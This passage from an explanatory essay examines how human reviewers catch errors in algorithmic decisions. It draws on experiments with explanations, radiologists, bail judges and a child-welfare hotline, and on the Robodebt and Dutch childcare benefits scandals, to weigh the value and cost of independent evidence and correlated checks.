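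None of this overturns what Bansal and colleagues found with older models. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals the prediction and the explanation in separate stages to isolate their effects, and concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support. The best evidence that explanations help also comes from one type of task.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

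*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) argues that people accept wrong answers partly because checking them takes too much effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will do neither. On this view, earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't save enough work. For example, judging a beer review is easy without help, and the written arguments about the logic questions were hard to follow.

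Five studies tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. The 731 online participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its path, and whenever the suggested exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. The studies measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

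In the first study, a highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. The estimated reduction was 1.74 on the scale of the study's statistical model (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). Accuracy in the large mazes also rose, so people hadn't simply become more suspicious. A later study with 114 new participants found the same effect, and also found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

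The second study gave the path in words ("left, up, right" and so on). This description contained the same information as the highlighted path but did no better than the suggestion alone. Another version, which turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, reduced overreliance to zero, although only 15 people saw it, with three wrong suggestions each.

So explanations can help people catch errors. The maze results also support Fok and Weld's verifiability thesis, that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the answer. But being able to verify an answer in principle isn't enough. People could follow the written path square by square, but they still accepted about as many wrong exits as they did with no explanation. In small mazes, the highlighted path was easy to check but added nothing, because the maze was easy too. The thesis fits the results well if it means quick and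 efficient verification, which Fok and Weld do mention.

Fok and Weld also list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them the explanation didn't allow verification, and in 21 of those the person and the AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone. They did beat it in the other three, which include both types of task in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, but they also did so without explanations. In all five cases where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together beat the better of the two alone. The split is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable when the results were already available. Their list also counts the mazes as a single success, so it doesn't show that the written paths failed.

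The maze experiments are also close to a best case because every wrong suggestion came with an explanation that contained visible proof of the mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems don't provide such ideal explanations. To turn the path blue at the right point, the software also had to detect that the path had crossed a wall, so this version was really an error alarm. A benefits system couldn't raise such an alarm about the bakery worker's duplicated wage, because nothing in its input record shows that the figure is false.

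### What the participants could see

Most participants in the experiments on explanations were lay people doing short tasks. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' study took about 17 seconds per review. Errors were also frequent.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of AI answers that were wrong | What participants could see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bansal and colleagues, reviews | Online workers | 16% | The whole review |
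| Bansal and colleagues, logic | Online workers | 35% | The whole question |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Clinicians | 33% | The whole patient description |
| Mammography, as described in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Radiologists | 30%, after ten right answers | The mammogram |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Online workers | 20% | The whole maze |

Reviewers at work could well miss more errors than these participants did, because a case handler who has confirmed correct flags for months may be less alert than someone who sees an error every few minutes. But a professional who is accountable for her decisions has more reason to check than someone earning a few dollars online, and the bonus in the maze study made people more careful.

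Another problem is that most of these experiments score the final decision, which does not separate noticing an error from finding the right answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a cleaner design. People see chains of reasoning, some with a planted error, and have to name the faulty step or say that there is none. The researchers can then count false alarms as well as errors caught.

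The last column of the table matters most for the claim about independent evidence, because it shows that participants always had the complete input and that nobody had planted a false entry in it. A sufficiently skilled and careful person could therefore, in principle, have found all of the AI's mistakes from the record. Explanations often failed to help even with these mistakes, and there is no reason to expect them to do better with a duplicated wage. But none of these experiments measures how much the payslip would help. To measure that, researchers would have to give the payslip to some reviewers but not others, and show all of them the same explanation.

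## Do reviewers who have other information catch more errors?

For months, staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk-scoring tool that sometimes showed the wrong score because of a technical fault. They also had other information about each family. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether people depart from an algorithm more often when it is wrong.

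### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

When someone calls the hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, meaning a social worker will investigate it. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool to help with this decision. It estimates how likely the authorities are to remove each child from home and how likely someone is to report the child again, and it turns the highest estimate into a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score for any child was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

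The workers saw the score without an explanation or the data behind it. But they had heard the call, and they could open a county database with hundreds of items on the people involved, such as criminal records and earlier contact with child-welfare services. The tool took its inputs from the same database, through queries that sometimes returned a zero where the database held something else. The database itself was still correct, so workers could use it as independent evidence to catch this particular error.

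To find the wrong scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the tool's inputs afterwards and compared the new score with the one the worker had seen. The two were usually the same or close. The analysis covers 11,802 reports and leaves out those that the law required the county to investigate anyway.

Workers screened in 66% of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, so they went against 34% of the labels. Where the recalculated score didn't justify the label, they still screened in 57% and went against 43%. The 34% includes these wrong labels, so workers must have gone against right labels less than 34% of the time, which puts d' above 0.24.

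The pattern was clearer when the displayed score was too low. Among reports displayed with scores between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. That corresponds to a d' (a measure of how well workers distinguished the two groups) of roughly 0.8. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, it was about as likely to go to investigation whatever score the worker saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

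De-Arteaga and colleagues found the difference between the two kinds of error somewhat surprising. One possible reason for it is that the fault mostly left information out of the score. When a score was too low, a worker who opened the database could see the earlier case that was missing, but there may have been nothing so obvious to find when a score was too high.

The social workers' later decisions suggest that these departures were often sensible. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others.

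None of this evidence comes from a randomised test of access to information. Every worker had the call and the database, so there is no comparison group without them. The fault didn't affect reports at random either. A family with no history had no records for a query to lose, so the reports with scores that were too low probably came from families with longer records, and workers might have screened in many of those reports without any tool.

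The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard because some inputs had changed as the case moved on, for example when staff identified a different person as the perpetrator. If investigations led to such changes, screening a report in could have raised the recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

Workers could also depart from a wrong score without noticing that it was wrong. A worker who heard an alarming call might screen it in despite a score of 12 and never wonder where the 12 came from. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its input values, but that they might equally have trusted the display and stopped looking at the database. These workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and staff who joined later might be less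 skilled at reading the raw data.

Extra information can improve oversight only if it exists, reviewers use it, and they use it well. Gaube and colleagues similarly write that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. The hotline workers seem to have met all three requirements for many of the scores that were too low. They didn't meet all three for many that were too high, but we can't tell from the data whether the database held nothing useful in those cases or the workers didn't look.

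### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) randomised what information 227 radiologists had when reading chest X-rays from a sample of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on X-rays alone and gave a probability for each possible finding.

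Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patient cases, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

A patient's history can matter a lot in a particular case. An opaque area on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, which the AI had no way of knowing, pus from pneumonia is a likely explanation. Cancer becomes more likely if there has been no cough.

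Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. Participants' stated probabilities differed from it by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Access to the history reduced this distance by 4.0%, or roughly 0.01. Access to the AI's predictions made no significant difference on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. There was no clear sign that the history helped more or less when the AI's predictions were on the screen.

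This is good evidence that people can hold useful information that an AI system lacks, but the effect is small and may be partly an artefact. The five experts who set the right answers had also read the history, so some of the improvement could have come from participants and experts reading the same notes, whether or not the notes led to a better diagnosis. The 4.0% is also an average over all cases, so it doesn't measure how many of the AI's mistakes the history helped participants catch.

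A clinical history is also weaker evidence than a payslip. The payslip records the fact in dispute, while a cough noted in a history only makes one explanation more likely than another. An office that gives its reviewers background material like a clinical history should probably expect a modest increase in the errors they catch.

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes two experiments that looked more directly at errors. In both, people received an AI's suggestions and contextual information about the environment in which they were making decisions. When the AI was perfect, the extra information made people agree with it more. When the AI was imperfect, the information helped people recognise when and in what situations it was wrong, and they over-relied on it less often. Greater suspicion alone would have lowered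 agreement with the perfect AI as well. The information therefore seems to have improved sensitivity, which explanations often failed to do, though this conclusion rests on comparing two separate experiments.

Researchers call it information asymmetry when the person and the AI know different things about a case. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), Hemmer and colleagues identified it in 2024 as one of two sources of complementary performance, along with differences in capability. Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

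If this is right, a reviewer's usefulness depends on how much she knows that the AI doesn't, rather than on how much she knows in total. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) simulates a person and a model who each see some features of a case. The more features they had in common, the less they gained from combining their judgments within a single case. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which people improved more with an AI model whose information complemented their own. If the AI already sees the tax register but not payslips, giving a case handler twenty more fields from the register may therefore help less than giving her one payslip.

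### Testing whether experts know something the system doesn't

An organisation may not know whether its reviewers have useful information of their own. Comparing their accuracy with the system's won't settle it, because an expert can know something important and still make worse decisions overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing whether the expert's decisions still predict the outcomes in pairs of cases with identical inputs.

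Suppose a benefits office finds 100 pairs of flagged claimants, where the two claimants in each pair have identical input records. A case handler has decided whether to cancel or confirm each flag, and full investigations have since shown which flags were wrong. For each pair, we swap her two decisions and check whether she would have made more or fewer errors.

| What happened in the pair | Pairs | Effect of swapping her decisions |
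| --- | --- | --- |
| She treated both claimants the same, or both flags turned out the same | 90 | No change |
| She cancelled the wrong flag and confirmed the right one | 9 | Two more errors |
| She cancelled the right flag and confirmed the wrong one | 1 | Two fewer errors |

Only ten pairs are informative. If the case handler had only the record, she could not have told the two claimants in a pair apart, and each of the ten would be a coin toss. The chance of nine or more successes in ten tosses is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. She very probably knew something that was not in the record, perhaps because she had phoned some of the claimants.

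In the notation used earlier for the truth T and the record R, with D for her decision, the test tries to reject the hypothesis that

I(T; D | R) = 0

which means that her decision carries no information about the truth for someone who already knows the record. In practice, Alur and colleagues have a computer swap each pair's decisions with a probability of one half, repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often the swapped decisions contain no more errors than the real ones. If exact matches are scarce, the test can use pairs that are nearly the same, at some cost in reliability.

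They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whether to hospitalise each patient or send them home. They compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk from 0 to 23 based on nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure. A decision to hospitalise counted as right if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. A decision to discharge counted as wrong if either of these happened or if the patient was back in hospital within 30 days.

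| Rule | Patients hospitalised | Correct decisions | Share of patients with a bad outcome hospitalised | Share of other patients discharged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Hospitalise if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Hospitalise if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Judging by correct decisions alone, the hospital should follow the score. But Alur and colleagues also matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair changed the number of errors in 44 pairs and increased it in 42 of them. This would almost never happen by chance (p < 0.001), so the doctors must have used information that the score leaves out. They may have considered whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the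 score and may not appear in the health record.

A doctor's decision can influence the outcome, which complicates the result. Patients in hospital are easier to operate on, and an urgent procedure counts as a bad outcome, so hospitalising someone could help make the decision look right. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't allow for such effects. In these hospitals a separate specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

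The finding also applies only to a score with nine inputs. A system that read the whole health record might capture some of what the doctors knew. It would also be hard to test this way, since few patients match on hundreds of fields.

The radiology experiment contains similar evidence. Among cases with similar AI predictions, the radiologists rated the condition as more likely when it was present than when it was absent. They therefore knew something that the AI's prediction did not convey, although some of it may have come from the X-ray itself, which a person can read differently from the AI.

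### When judges override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents the strongest evidence that reviewers with extra information can make matters worse. It examines 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in which 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided whether to release defendants before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or committing a new crime.

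For each defendant, the judge received a report with an algorithm's recommendation, two risk scores from 1 to 6, and all the factors behind them. The report also contained what Angelova and colleagues call private information, which the algorithm did not use. This included details of the charges, where the defendant lived, and any concerns a court officer had noted, such as a threat to a witness. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

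The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. To find out whether these overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which separates skill from leniency. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the outcome with that of releasing the 80% to whom the algorithm gave the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it using the near-random assignment of judges to cases.

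In a 2025 study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The 69% is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90%. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently not just by luck, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half.

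The weaker and stronger judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information it had in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. Angelova and colleagues showed this by building a model of each group that predicted its release decisions from the algorithm's information alone, leaving out anything else the judges might have known or felt about a defendant. The stronger judges did better than their model, so their private information was helping. The weaker judges did worse than theirs and would have done better to apply their own habits consistently to the algorithm's information and ignore everything else.

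For example, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the concerns noted in the report. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, although that arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant. In a survey, they attached more importance than the stronger judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive, and one objection to it is that they sorted the judges by results before looking for differences.

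The study shows that giving reviewers information and the authority to act on it doesn't guarantee good oversight. Because all the judges had the private information, we can't conclude that they would have done better without it.

This result is compatible with the hotline study, where people who overrode the tool tended to do so in the right places, because the two studies measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether workers departed more from wrong scores than from right ones. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges beat an algorithm that was working normally, which is a harder test that the hotline workers might also have failed. The kind of information differed too. A hotline worker could look up whether a family had an earlier case, and if the score had missed it, the score was wrong. A judge who reads that a defendant is homeless has to guess whether that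 affects the risk, and by how much.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Reviewers can also go wrong when all their information is relevant. In the radiology experiment, the best possible combination of the radiologists' judgments and the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than either alone. It scored 0.88 on a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the AI alone scored 0.85. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved towards them, closing 18.3% of the usual gap between their judgments and the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

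Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists revised their estimates. In simplified form,

log odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds without the AI)

A perfect reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count the AI's prediction only for what it added to her own information. In the version that fitted best, d was 0.88 and b was 0.26, which means the radiologists gave the AI's prediction about a quarter of the weight it deserved as evidence on its own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

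*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also finds automation neglect. Participants gave weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. Other reviewers err in the opposite direction, such as the radiologists who went along with wrong mammogram grades. A warning against over-reliance could therefore make some reviewers worse.

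Underweighting the AI's predictions cannot by itself explain why they sometimes did harm. Someone who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition, and the AI gives a particular patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, that figure suggests the patient is more likely than average to have the condition. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious shadow should expect an AI looking at the same image to give a high probability. Since 30% is lower than she should expect, it should make her less confident that the condition is present. When the AI gave middling probabilities like this, the radiologists in the experiment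 on average raised their estimates, whereas a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

People outside radiology make this mistake too. Experiments by Enke and Zimmermann, published in 2017, showed that people systematically overlook correlations between their sources of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds on those experiments and proves that seeing an informative AI prediction can lead people who make this mistake to worse decisions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

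Extra information that overlaps with the system's own can be harmful for the same reason. Suppose a case handler starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the bakery worker hid income, and a register figure of 1,400 euros is four times as likely if the worker did. Seeing the figure should raise the case handler's estimate to 80%. If she then treats the system's flag as a separate sign of the same strength, she will reach 94%, and if she does the same with a second database that copies the register, she will reach 98%. But the flag and the second database only repeat the register's information, so her estimate should still be 80%.

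## What evidence could reviewers be given for each case, and at what cost?

The benefits office can give a case handler more than an output and its explanation in four main ways. It can show her the input record beside the output, open the whole case file to her, make a fresh inquiry, or have someone assess the case before seeing the output. These methods catch different errors, and each takes some of the time the office hoped the system would save.

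### The record and the file

Showing the case handler the input record is usually the cheapest of these options, because the system already has the data. The handler can then catch faulty inferences and any false entry that conflicts with another field.

The screen has to show the values the system actually used. At the Allegheny hotline, the database was correct but the tool's inputs were not, so a screen that copied the database would have hidden the fault.

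The record alone won't reveal a plausible false entry or a missing fact, and if the record is long, the reviewer may overlook the field that matters. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against interfaces that give reviewers too much information.

The full case file adds material that the system never processed, such as letters, scanned forms, notes of telephone calls and earlier decisions. It can reveal a missing fact, but only if someone has filed the document containing it. For example, the case handler won't see a claimant's letter correcting her declaration if it is still in the post room.

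A file can also contain earlier suspicions that look like independent evidence. If a colleague once wrote "probably under-reports income" because the same system had flagged the claimant before, the note adds no evidence to the current flag, but a hurried reviewer could easily mistake it for a second opinion.

### A fresh inquiry

An inquiry means seeking information from outside the file by interviewing the claimant, calling the bakery, querying a registry, or requesting a payslip. It's the only one of the four that can bring in a fact nobody has recorded yet, so it can expose false entries and missing facts that the other three would not reveal.

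Checking with the registry or the claimant can still fail. The registry may have taken its figure from the same faulty return. The claimant has an interest in the outcome and may misremember or lie, so her account is most useful when it points to something the office can check, such as a payroll return that the bakery sent twice. Sometimes nobody answers, and two government schemes, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands, did a lot of damage in how they handled missing answers.

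### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, commonly called Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits. It compared the income they had reported each fortnight to Centrelink, the social security agency, with their yearly earnings in tax office data. The scheme relied heavily on averaging, which estimates fortnightly income by spreading the yearly total evenly over the year. But the law required using the amount a person had actually earned in each fortnight, as Community Legal Centres Australia explains in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

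Suppose a student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then studies for the other half, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. The tax office correctly records her income for the year as 26,000 dollars. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars while on benefits.

Her situation would not have been unusual. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people who don't work standard full-time hours, and is particularly unsuitable for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide. The Commission concluded that averaging as the scheme used it did not produce accurate results.

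According to the commission's text, which Self-Employed Australia reproduces, Centrelink's compliance officers used to examine the file, contact the recipient and use their legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, the government could act on the tax data even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Recipients who didn't supply details to contradict the figure faced a debt and possibly a 10% penalty. Many had to track down old payslips and bank statements.

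In Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia, Justice Davies ordered, with both sides' consent, that averaged income data alone are not enough to establish a debt. By then the robodebt scheme had already reached many people. Mortgage Business, in *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, put the total at 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

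The EDPS attributes the failure of oversight mainly to incentives. Many employees processed debt notices without proper review, and management set targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. This explanation is compatible with a lack of evidence, and fixing only one of the two problems would not have been enough. A conscientious employee who had the yearly total and the student's reports could have noticed that the fortnightly figures were only averages, so the alleged debt had no proper basis. But she would have needed payslips or equivalent records to work out which recipients owed money.

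A reviewer can sometimes tell from the record that an output is unsupported, even though she can't tell whether it is wrong. If she has the authority to reject unsupported outputs, she can prevent a lot of harm without any new evidence, though she still can't determine the right outcome in each case.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In the Netherlands, the tax authority's benefits office wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and made some of them repay thousands of euros in childcare benefits. One of its tools was a risk classification model, which it used from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month the model gave every new or changed application a score between 0 and 1, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand.

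Staff didn't see the risk score, so deference to a high score can't explain what went wrong. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, states that staff knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, similarly reports in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the employee handling a case could not see which indicators had produced the score. However, people who receive only the riskiest applications may still expect to find something.

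Staff compared each application with the legal requirements and, if something seemed incorrect, asked the parent for documents. The ministry acknowledged that when parents didn't send the documents, or the office didn't record them properly, the office wrongly corrected the benefit. This happened even though staff were making a fresh inquiry without having seen the score, which seems like good oversight.

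*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a review by the benefits office with two professors as outside advisers, shows how often documents were missing. Staff examined 600 of the roughly 26,000 childcare applications that the model had selected. They took 100 from each of six groups, five defined by outcome and one of officially recognised victims of the scandal. The totals therefore don't represent all selected applications.

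| What happened | All 600 applications | The 100 in the group whose benefit the office stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff asked for documents | 448 | 92 |
| The reply was missing or incomplete | 221 | 88 |
| Staff then sent a reminder | 71 | 6 |
| The parent objected or asked for a revision | 67 | 30 |
| The office accepted the objection or request | 46 | 21 |

In 88 of the 100 stopped cases, the office had asked for documents but had not received, or had not recorded, a full reply. It sent a reminder in only six of these cases. The law required a reminder and a further deadline before the office could stop a benefit, but in some of its procedures the office stopped the benefit and sent the reminder at the same time. Staff didn't often telephone either. The review's summary counts telephone contact with the parent or a third party in 96 of the 600 cases, although its breakdown by group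 adds up to only 48.

A missing or incomplete reply is weak evidence that a parent is not entitled to a benefit. Suppose half of the selected parents are entitled, and 40% of the entitled parents and 60% of the others don't send complete documents. An office that stops the benefit for all parents with incomplete documents will be wrong in 40% of those cases.

The model doesn't seem to have made the treatment harsher, since the review found no sign that staff handled these applications more severely than those from other checks. In a comparison group that the office had selected for large benefit amounts, staff sent reminders in only 14 of 197 cases with missing or incomplete replies. The office's inquiries were apparently weak in general. The review didn't judge whether individual decisions were right, and this can't be determined from the accepted objections, because they come only from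 parents who objected.

Mistakes in these checks may also have affected later ones. The Ministerie van Financiën explained that the office used the results of manual checks as new examples to train the model to recognise incorrect applications. If staff recorded an application as incorrect because a document had gone missing, the model could have learned to select similar families for checks.

### A judgment made before seeing the output

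In the fourth arrangement, the reviewer assesses the case and records her own answer before she sees the system's. If the two differ, she or a colleague looks at the case more closely. The EDPS suggests this for tasks that aren't urgent, partly because it lets an organisation see how often people abandon their own answer after seeing the system's. It also describes having two people assess a case without knowing each other's decision.

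Showing a reviewer the data without the system's conclusion can expose faulty inferences, because she has to draw her own conclusion instead of checking whether the system's seems reasonable. It also protects her from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

If a reviewer works from the same record as the system, a wage entered twice will mislead her too. Their agreement will then look like confirmation, though both relied on the same false entry. She also needs the payslip to catch the error.

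### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose an office has two checks, and each misses 10% of wrong outputs. If the misses are unrelated, both checks will miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. More generally, if each check misses a share p of the errors, then

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the checks always miss the same errors. The first term is how often both would miss by chance. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often than chance their misses coincide. (Each check either misses an error or doesn't, so its variance is p(1 − p), and multiplying this by ρ gives the covariance.)

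| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column shows the share of errors missed by the first check that the second check catches, which is what the office pays for. At a correlation of 0.5, a second check that catches 90% of errors when used alone catches less than half of those the first one missed.

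A source of evidence is independent of a given error if that error doesn't make the source more likely to be wrong. A database copied from the tax register isn't independent of false entries that were already in the register. It shows 1,400 euros whenever the register does, whatever the claimant earned. The correlation is 1, so the formula reduces to p² + p(1 − p) = p, and the office is back at 10%. Ten more copies wouldn't change that. A copy made before the duplicate payroll return arrived could help, though, because it would still show 700 euros.

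Checks that use separate sources can still miss the same errors. Two case handlers may have learned from the same manual that refunds of travel costs count as income. If the manual is wrong, they will make the same mistake even if one works from payslips and the other from bank statements. To estimate how correlated the checks' misses are, an office has to run both checks on the same cases and find out afterwards which outputs were wrong.

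A second check also adds false alarms. If each check flags 5% of correct outputs, and the false alarms are unrelated, the two together will flag 9.75%. An office that reverses any output flagged by either check will catch more errors, but it will also reverse almost twice as many correct outputs as it would with one check.

### What the checks cost

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. All four groups concluded that the approach was inefficient and that they couldn't finish that way. One participant complained, "You still had to read everything". The researchers set the time limit and didn't measure how many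 errors participants caught, so the study doesn't show how long a good check takes.

The costs grow quickly with the type of check. If a case handler needs two minutes to read an input record, 1,000 flags take about 33 hours. If an inquiry takes half an hour of staff time, they take 500. (These times are invented, and real ones will vary a lot between offices.)

People also have to wait while staff make inquiries. In the Dutch system, according to the Ministerie van Financiën, a check delayed the first payment on a new application by one month and sometimes several, which could put parents in financial difficulty. People who already received the benefit kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. To keep the delays short, the office limited the number of checks to what its staff could handle. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* reports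 that the benefit was reduced or stopped in 60% to 70% of the applications selected by the model, so the check didn't lower the benefit in the other 30% to 40%.

Giving reviewers more evidence usually exposes more personal data to more people. A payslip shows what the bakery worker earned, but a bank statement may also reveal her medical bills, her donations and where she spends her evenings. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that the benefits office had broken data protection law by processing nationality data it didn't need, including the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. It urged organisations to reconsider who needs access to which data, and for what purpose. A case handler who wants to check one month's wages should therefore ask for one payslip before asking for a year of bank statements.

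Reviewers can also have too many cases to use the evidence they get. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and its advisers had the authority to change the result. The EDPS lists excessive workloads among the reasons they could not oversee the algorithm meaningfully, along with poor training, unclear guidelines and managers who discouraged changes. Giving the advisers more evidence about each job seeker would probably not have helped.

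### Does a full review amount to deciding the case again?

The grading study illustrates a common objection to independent review. If a reviewer has to gather the evidence and reach her own conclusion in every case, she is doing the job the system was supposed to take over, and the organisation might as well not have bought it.

How much the cost of thorough review matters depends on what the system does. If a system decides every claim, it saves no work on the claims that staff decide again. But a system that only selects a few claims for investigation can still save a lot of work, even if staff investigate all of those thoroughly. About 583,000 Dutch households received childcare benefits when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported in 2020, far more than staff could check by hand. Full inquiries into the selected applications would have been expensive, but much less so than inquiries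 into all of them.

The usual answer is to reserve close scrutiny for doubtful or high-stakes cases. The graders came to the same view and proposed concentrating on tests with zero or full marks, unusual answers, students on the borderline of failing, and marks the AI was least confident about. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations reviewing only a sample of decisions include more high-risk or low-confidence ones.

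Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong, and an inquiry takes half an hour and catches 90% of errors. Inquiries into all 1,000 would take 500 hours and find 90 errors. If the office can pick 200 flags that include 70 of the wrong ones, it will find 63 errors in 100 hours, compared with 18 on average if it picks 200 at random.

This works only if the office can tell which cases are doubtful, and the system's confidence is not always a good guide. The bakery worker's flag had a score of 0.92 because the false register entry made the case look clear. An office that examined only low-confidence flags would miss her case. The office could instead select cases by data source, such as all claims that depend on a single payroll return, and add some at random to look for unexpected errors. Reviewers may choose badly if they select cases themselves, since Faas and colleagues report that some participants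 also considered concentrating on the tests that were easiest or most fun to check.

Targeting also determines who has to go through the checks. The Dutch model's 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications included a disproportionate number from people without Dutch nationality, without a partner, or with a family income below 20,000 euros. The Ministerie van Financiën said this was partly because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias. These families had to produce documents and wait for their money more often than others, and doing so was hardest for them.

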